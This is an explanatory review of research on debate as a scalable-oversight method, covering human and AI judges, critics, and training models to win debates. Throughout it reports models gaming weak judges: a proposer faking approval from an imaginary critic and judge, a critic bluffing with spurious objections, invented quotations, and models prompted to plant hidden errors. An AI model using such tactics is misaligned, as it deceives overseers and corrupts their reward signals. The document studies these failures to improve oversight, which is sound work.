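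In 38% of the debates that ended with the wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to prevent. In 25% of these debates the judge stopped after a single round, and in 8% the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. A better judge would not have solved every problem, because in 46% of these debates the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

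Resistance to manipulation may be harder to teach. In the detective study, people who reported experience judging debates were no more accurate than others, and people who reported being familiar with a particular manipulative style were just as likely to side with the debater using it. Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 30% identified it, and almost half of the people who read an ordinary debate also reported noticing bias. Warning judges about manipulation could therefore make them suspicious of honest debaters too.

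Self-reported experience is a poor proxy for training with feedback, so these results don't show that training would fail. But Liu and colleagues cite studies in which professional court judges, despite their training, were susceptible to anchoring and made errors in statistical reasoning. Checklists have made different judges' decisions more alike, though not necessarily more accurate.

Developers could instead discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, keeping only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three quarters of them. In the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Filtering by confidence may therefore help only on some tasks.

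None of these studies gave the same debates to trained and untrained judges, so the difference between 84% in 2023 and 58% in 2026 is weak evidence about the value of training. Differences in the stories, the highlighted quotes and the chance to question the debaters could all account for it. Michael and colleagues also note that their human debaters may not have found the most effective dishonest strategies. Their judges' high accuracy therefore depended partly on how good those debaters were at deceiving them.

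## When does debate help a weaker AI judge?

AI judges can read thousands of debates cheaply, so researchers can vary the debaters, the judge and the task far more than with human judges. Inference-only experiments train neither debater and test whether debate improves the judge's decisions.

Whether debate helps depends on what it is compared with. Debate can beat consultancy merely because a lone consultant misleads the judge. The harder test is whether the judge does better with debate than alone.

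### When the judge cannot see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the hidden-story set-up described earlier. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. They shared a limit of 900 words over three rounds. As in Michael and colleagues' study, software marked the genuine quotes.

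| Judge | Alone, without the story | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the AI judge working alone was guessing. With the full story, it was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between these two results. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

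The researchers selected the 21 human judges from 30 people after a training phase. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. Counting only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. When the judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotes.

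The verified quotes were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story that supported the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way to tell. Their experiment tests whether competition between debaters reveals evidence that the judge lacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding a text from the judge doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas future AI systems will probably also surpass their judges in reasoning and persuasiveness.

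### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with gaps in information and in ability between debaters and judge. Three of their nine question sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, which included mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters and differed only in ability. The ninth set used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models took turns as judge.

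Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The table compares debate with the judge working alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

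When nothing was hidden from them, only one of the four judges benefited from debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was already as capable as the debaters, so we can learn little from its result about overseeing a stronger model. The two judges of intermediate ability are the most informative, and they gained little or nothing. Even when the article was hidden, no judge did as well after a debate as it did when it could read the article.

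Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding tended to make it less accurate. A weak judge may have relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that models have had little practice at judging, since their training mostly involves answering questions directly. Training them to judge debates might therefore help.

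Debate had a clearer advantage when the model could choose which answer to defend. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, although it also rejected more of the right ones.

That trade can be worthwhile in training, which depends on how much more often right answers win than wrong ones.

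### Adding a critic to code, logic and mathematics

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did not meaningfully improve on consultancy with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, or with Qwen3-8B debating and Qwen3-4B judging. In May, Elasky and colleagues reported substantial gains with some stronger models. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In June they added competition mathematics.

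The proposer first solved the problem. The critic read the solution and said whether it agreed, and then each side made two speeches. The judge was a weaker model from the same family. It could see the problem and the solution, so nothing was hidden from it, and it had to decide whether the solution was correct.

The researchers scored the judge with *macro-F1*. They first calculated a separate score for each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

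F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the judge correctly gave that verdict, FP the number of times it wrongly gave it, and FN the number of times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that approved everything from a proposer who is right 60.8% of the time would have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the June update, gives these macro-F1 scores:

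| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
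| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The May paper covered the five logic and code pairings. Measured in points of 0.01 macro-F1, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 for both Gemini and the larger Qwen pair, and by 15.7 for Opus. The differences for gpt-oss (+1.4) and the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2) were not statistically significant. In mathematics, the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss both improved, bringing the total to five gains in eight pairings.

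One reader objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to a judge that divides its verdicts evenly, and that debate might encourage this even if the judge were guessing. The researchers replied by reporting ordinary accuracy, which rose by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points in the same five cases. Debate also improved Youden's J, a statistic that is 0 for any judge that guesses at random.

In the mathematics results, the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Consultants had persuaded the weaker judges to accept wrong answers, and for gpt-oss, debate only avoided that harm. Debate brought a sizeable gain over showing the judge only the solution in four of the eight pairings.

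The most encouraging result is for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the debating model solved 62.5%. After a debate, Gemini 3 Flash could still tell right solutions from wrong ones with a score of 0.906.

### The critic has to know better than the judge

Every model in the May paper was better at checking solutions than at producing them, even the models for which debate made no difference, so that ability isn't enough for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor was the critic's score at telling right solutions from wrong ones minus the judge's score when it saw only the solution. The critic scored higher than the judge in the three pairings that benefited, slightly lower for gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair.

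To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge of the larger Qwen pair's programming debates with the stronger 122-billion-parameter model that had been debating. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but its score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to about 3, because the new judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

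The judge's instructions also affected the size of the gain. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions when no critic was present. A simpler prompt raised its consultancy score to 0.774 and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this smaller figure more reliable. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might also shrink.

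A better critic helps only if the judge uses its points. In samples of correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings had worked through the solution themselves after at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so after 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, the gpt-oss judge tended to summarise the two opinions instead of checking them.

The June update suggests that the successful judges were less independent than they had seemed. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the researchers conclude that judges often approved whatever the critic said, despite instructions to check both sides.

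This matters more for training than for labelling. Copying a good critic produces good labels as long as the critic is trying to be right. The critics in these experiments had no reward for misleading anyone, but a critic trained to win would. Another reader noted that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and might therefore miss the same errors. The researchers agreed this was likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

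### Most of the gain came from one message

In the three pairings that benefited in May, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first message. A developer who only needs labels could therefore end the debate after the first critique and ask for a verdict.

The critique mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. They approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails or an example grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

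When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it approved too few correct answers to puzzles it could not solve. Adding the critic's first message raised its approval rate by 33.3 percentage points for correct solutions and by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

More text from the proposer's side did not substitute for debate. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues used two consultants, each defending its own solution. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one lost 5.6 points.

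These results concern finished models that were not trained to use later rounds well. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a reply from the proposer helped more when the judge was weaker.

### Why a few fact checks made judges worse

In the theorems about debate, the players narrow their dispute to one small claim, and the judge checks that claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies free-form debate, in which the debaters argue as they like. A judge who can check only a few facts then has to decide which facts matter.

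*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, which were the basis for 106 questions. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economic position compared with its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated each question three times, with one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one.

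The judge could not read the description, but it could ask another model whether the text supported a statement. That model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

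With the larger judge, two checks increased the number of debates won by the dishonest debater from about 6 to about 30 out of 318. A review of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong found two main causes.

Misleading answers from the fact-checking model caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but did not mention any dispute, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The model answered "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying.

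The second cause was that the judge chose poorly what to check. It picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and when the fact-checker confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that the debater's whole case was stronger. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

With only one or two checks, a single misleading result can dominate the verdict. More checks give the judge a chance to put that result in context, which may explain why the larger judge recovered. But the figure for twenty checks comes from only 39 debates. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 5.3%, as with five checks, the chance of seeing none would be about 12%. The experiment is better evidence that a few checks can do harm than that twenty checks remove the problem.

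The low error rate without any checks also needs explaining, because the debaters had no verified quotes and the dishonest one could have invented facts. Llama 3.3 70B may have been bad at lying. Some of the right answers may also have been easy to guess from the question and the two answers alone, but the experiment did not include a judge who saw only those.

A better fact-checker would prevent much of the first problem. Letting the opponent choose which claim the judge checks, as in the 2018 theory, might reduce the second, since the honest debater has no reason to choose an irrelevant claim.

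### How much weaker can the judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap between judge and debaters grows. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. They then gave each model separate Elo ratings for judging debates and for debating. The debaters won when the judge picked the wrong answer. If the judge's rating is E_G and the debaters' is E_H, the judge's chance of being right is

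p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the judge is right half the time. With a 400-point advantage, it is right about 91% of the time.

On questions designed to test truthfulness, models with more general ability were better judges, but debates between them were not harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result, because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, neither judging skill nor debating skill depended much on general ability.

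They then used the ratings to model *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. Adding steps narrows the gap at each step but adds another chance of failure, so the researchers calculated the best number of steps for each overall gap.

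"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that debate has a 51.7% chance of success when the gap in general ability between the first supervisor and the final model is 400 points. The chance falls towards 50% as the gap grows. Three other oversight games, such as finding hidden backdoors in code, had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5% at the same gap. This comparison makes debate look much better than it should. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing, while random players almost never win the other games.

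The estimate is also uncertain. Each question set contributed only 20 questions, and the models' general ratings spanned just 274 points, so the estimate for a 400-point gap assumes that the observed trends continue beyond the data. It gives little reason to assume that debate will keep working as the gap between models and their judges grows, though it does not show that debate would fail at 400 points.

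### Where debate has helped

Debate has most clearly helped when debaters could give the judge useful information it lacked. In the reading experiments, debaters quoted from a text the judge couldn't see, and a program verified the quotes. In code and logic tasks, critics found errors that the judge would have missed but could understand once they were pointed out.

In the second situation, a judge that is too weak cannot use the critic's points, and one that is nearly as good as the critic hardly needs them. Elasky and colleagues could not determine exactly where these limits lie, because they had only eight pairings and used harder puzzles for the most capable models. The judge's general ability did not predict which of the May pairings would benefit. What a judge already knows can also make a debate look more effective than it was, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but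 Weaker AI Models Do Not* stresses the need to account for what the judge believed beforehand.

Whether debate helps also depends on the task. A judge who cannot solve a logic puzzle can still test a proposed rule against the example grids. A flaw in a scientific proposal, such as a hidden causal assumption, may be much harder to confirm, even after a critic points it out. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with such tasks but have not tested it on them. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used debate to review research code and found little or no benefit over a lone judge.

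## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Inference-only experiments don't show what debaters learn when training reinforces whatever wins. The model's answers should improve if sound arguments win most reliably, but if a trick wins more reliably, the model will learn that instead. To test this, researchers use questions with known answers, calculate the debaters' rewards without those answers, and track the model's accuracy during training.

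### The first trained debaters

In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge could not read, and trained the judge as well. The debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with an opponent. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures compare successive versions of the judge on debates between the same set of debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make any version of the judge more accurate.

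In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted to predict people's verdicts in earlier experiments. On 433 questions about stories the judge could not see, training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves.

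Refutation seems to have contributed little to this gain. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants' speeches side by side, neither written in reply to the other. It was also as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round ones.

Debaters in both experiments defended assigned answers, so neither experiment could show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. Experiments in 2026 measured this directly.

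### Training on a judge's approval alone

Training a model without a critic provides a baseline for judging what a critic adds. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model this way on grade-school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The required format left it little room to reason, so about four in five of its answers were wrong. During training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

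The same answers also misled other judges. A 14-billion-parameter model accepted 57% of the wrong answers produced before training and 77% of those produced after. A panel of models from three families, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers produced after training.

When the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed answer, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the result. But this remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that approves only answers matching its own will reject every correct answer it could not have found, and those are the answers for which people need scalable oversight.

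Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a judge's resistance to hacking depends on its own skill or on its lead over the model in training. If the lead matters, developers need a better judge for every more capable model, but if skill matters, a good judge might remain useful for longer.

Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight fixed judges in 12 pairings. Most of the wrong answers that the judges approved were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The strongest judge accepted one in which the model correctly worked out how many pictures each of three people had drawn, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

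This judge, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, at first accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers and later accepted 47%. Training therefore overcame (47 − 16)/(100 − 16) = 37% of its initial resistance. The figure was 82% for a three-billion-parameter judge from the same family and 98% for one with 1.5 billion. Size predicted this loss poorly across families, since Llama and OLMo judges of seven or eight billion parameters lost 67% and 85% of their resistance.

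Across the 12 pairings, this loss had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and −0.30 with its lead over the trained model. Only the first was statistically distinguishable from zero. The speed of the loss was also evidence against the lead as the explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it lost half its resistance after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge.

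These results favour the explanation based on the judge's own skill, but Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 pairings. Just one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model being trained.

None of the pairings raised accuracy by more than four points. The larger model improved more, by 5.4 points, when Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The smaller model did not improve detectably under either reward.

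### Adding a critic with best-of-N

Training runs are expensive and have many settings that can go wrong, so Arcadia Alignment first tested debate with best-of-N selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers could vary how strongly they selected for winning solutions, critiques or replies. The main experiment used only 28 questions, which covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The number was small partly because writing the debates cost about $500 per question.

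Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points, but on programming, accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critique reduced this over-fitting to the judge on programming and Lean proofs, lowering approval and raising accuracy. Letting the proposer reply helped further on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean. Giving the proposer more room to think did not explain the gains on programming and the puzzles, though on Lean it worked better than debate.

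Selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably improve accuracy over using an ordinary critique. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging the judge's scores across them made each solution's score more reliable. Selecting the most damaging critique helped little, except perhaps on programming problems when the proposer could reply.

One programming problem shows both the value and the limits of a stronger critique. A walker starts at the centre of a star and moves at random until it has visited every point, and the program must calculate the average number of steps. The proposer guessed a formula that fits the example in the problem. A weak critique tested the formula on a star with two arms of length one, miscalculated the average as 6, and decided that the formula matched. A strong critique also miscalculated the average, getting 4 instead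 of 5, but correctly concluded that the star was a counterexample. It reduced the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct from 59% to zero.

The true average is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The judge correctly rejected the formula, but the winning counterexample was also wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, and it apparently responded to a confidently stated calculation that it had not checked.

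The lack of benefit from selecting critiques is only weak evidence that training a critic is unnecessary. The results were too noisy to reveal a small gain, and in several cases selecting good solutions had already brought accuracy close to its maximum. The debaters also had no hidden reasoning, so critics sometimes listed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Full training might also produce solutions with flaws that an untrained critic would miss.

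### A critic that learned to bluff

In 2026, a team at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, ran a full training experiment on the harder problems in MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. The team trained one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to act as both proposer and critic, and used a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. In the short version of the debate, the critic wrote one message. The long version added a reply from the proposer and a final message from the critic.

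Proposal accuracy rose in every run. With the small judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers. When the Qwen model was also the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, because this judge could recognise almost all the correct solutions from the start.

After the first 50 steps of the long game, the small judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, typically as incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In the long game, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in its final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the change was slower and smaller.

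Proposal accuracy could still improve because a reward only has to rank answers correctly. But that ranking could easily fail, as the spurious objections show, because the critic gains from making correct solutions lose as often as wrong ones.

The accuracy results came from a single run of each method, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than for the rival method. The critic's behavior is less surprising, because it was rewarded for every rejection, faced no penalty for a false objection, and spoke last. The team suggests penalizing critics when the proposer can show that their objections are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

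### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues published the most detailed training experiment in August 2026. They used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The debating model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The debating model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon passed it.

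In the main version, Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a short critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. The same model learned both roles. The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without Bob, and with rewarding her for correct answers (RLVR).

On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by replacing the answer key with a judge. The two-point gain is based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

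A larger practical difference appeared as training continued past the peak, when accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its highest level with debate. The researchers could locate the peak because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see only the judge's approval, which kept rising as accuracy fell, and would not know when to stop training. The 72.6% figure therefore overstates how well training without a critic would work in practice.

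Accuracy also took longer to reach its peak with debate, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch was used to improve Alice's solutions.

### What the model learned without an opponent

When Alice trained alone, she learned to write comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated her steps.

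In one problem, a secretary types nine letters, always taking the top one from a pile to which the boss adds letters during the day. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come next, followed by some of the first seven, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct answer is 704. Alice's solution also described an imaginary Bob who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic, and the real judge accepted her answer of 128.

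When a real Bob took part, Alice stopped impersonating people, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. A solution that quotes Bob's approval is presumably less convincing when Bob's actual objection follows it. Bob could also point the judge to specific mistakes. In one debate, Alice calculated the minimum of an expression at a boundary value, and Bob pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce that value. The judge checked his claim and rejected her answer.

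These examples suggest why accuracy lasted, but Kenton and colleagues do not have a full explanation. They found that debate kept the judge's votes closely correlated with the truth for much longer, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every vote is right and about 0 if the votes are unrelated to the right answers. While the votes remain informative, a model gets more reward by learning to solve problems than by learning to persuade, but this reverses once the votes stop being informative.

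The researchers also found that persuasive tricks transfer easily. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, models trained with RLVR did much worse on new problems, while the ability to win the judge's approval carried over better. This may be because a mathematical skill helps with only a few kinds of problem, while the judge may have the same weakness on all of them. A model might therefore learn to use a trick widely after it works on a small number of problems.

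Bob did not become an honest critic. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. He learned to quibble about wording, but also to point out steps that Alice had skipped. In one debate he accused her of contradicting herself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and sided with her.

To see whether the players were still improving, the researchers matched each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither player clearly did better against the other's nearby versions. The researchers also saw no sign of the cycles of learning and forgetting that Irving and colleagues had warned about. These results are consistent with training having converged, but they do not rule out a winning strategy that neither player tried.

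### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The standard judge could solve many of the problems itself. To make it depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this weakened judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, letting Alice reply had made no difference.

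The extra round improved the results without making the arguments more honest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution when arguing before the weakened judge, accused her of misreading the problem, and put his claims in bold or capital letters. Alice replied in the same style and added accusations against Bob. Yet the judge examined the mathematics more closely when it had her reply, perhaps because conflicting claims about a calculation prompted it to check.

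This experiment suggests that another round of debate helps a judge more when the judge cannot work through the problem itself. Weakening the judge also widens the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters, so the experiment does not show whether the judge's ability or the gap matters more.

### Models told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate could train away bad behavior they had induced with a prompt. They told Alice to deceive the judge by solving the problem correctly in private, planting a subtle error, and making sure her final answer was wrong. Her accuracy started much lower than usual. Sometimes she revealed in her solution that she was supposed to be wrong.

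Alice learned during training to ignore the prompt. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as with normal instructions, and her solutions came to look the same as those of a normally prompted model. The judge still rewarded correct answers more often than wrong ones, so solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error. Her accuracy also recovered when she trained without a critic, but it then declined again as she learned to exploit the judge, whereas with debate the recovery lasted.

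With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict every time, by defending Alice's wrong answers and inventing flaws in her correct ones. Training did not stop Bob from claiming arithmetic errors that weren't there, and the judge often believed these claims. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a normally prompted Bob.

The rewards explain this difference. Alice usually lost reward by following her instruction to be wrong, whereas Bob often gained reward by following his instruction to invent flaws. Bob's standard instruction to be an honest broker had failed for the same reason, so the rewards overrode both good and bad instructions.

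Kenton and colleagues point out that a prompt is also a mild form of misalignment. The underlying model had already learned to solve problems and only had to disregard some text. They left the harder test, using a model that has learned misaligned behavior in earlier training, for later work.

### Keeping the critic from taking over

Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate, which left Alice with little to learn from. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and led to similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

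The limit also restricts honest criticism. An explanation of a missing case in a counting problem might fit in fifty words, but a subtle gap in a long proof may take a page to explain. As problems get harder, a fixed limit will block more of the objections that a judge most needs to hear. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players, and they consider it essential to find a less damaging restriction next.

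They tried several alternatives:

- Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one made hacking faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.
- Making Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, with no critic, lowered peak accuracy, and the later decline was steeper.
- Allowing draws, or using an existing model as a fixed critic, did no better than having no critic.

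The failure of the fixed critic seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was enough. Possibly, a proposer learns during a long training run to write solutions that a fixed critic cannot fault, and best-of-N selection would barely reveal this effect. But the experiments with fixed critics were preliminary and used different tasks and models from Arcadia Alignment's. Nobody has yet compared fixed and trained critics in the same full-scale training run.

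### Why did two similar experiments differ?

The MATS team and Kenton's group each trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. Proposal accuracy rose in both cases, but the two groups reached different conclusions about the judge.

| | MATS team | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder part of the public MATH collection | Private set similar to a difficult US competition |
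| Debating model | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debating model itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Starting point | Model could already solve most problems with enough room to reason | Model solved somewhat under two thirds |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens per message, the same as for the proposer | 50 to 150 words |
| Effect on the judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed about as reliable for much longer |

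Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training began, and they think this is why the MATS team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

The difficulty of the problems also affects how much reward a critic can get by being honest. If a proposer is right 95% of the time, a critic has a real error to report in only 5 debates out of 100, and can win the others only by attacking correct answers. When a third of the answers are wrong, a critic can get much more reward by finding real errors. The short limit on reasoning may have made the MATS team's critics less honest, because complaints about missing steps sound plausible when solutions have to be brief.

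The limits on the critic probably mattered too. Its 768 tokens come to roughly 500 words or more, several times what Bob could write. When Kenton's group removed Bob's limit, he dominated the game much as the Qwen critic had. The judge's quality is another likely cause, since the stronger judge in the MATS experiment resisted for longer and the weakened Gemini judge accepted Bob's bluffs.

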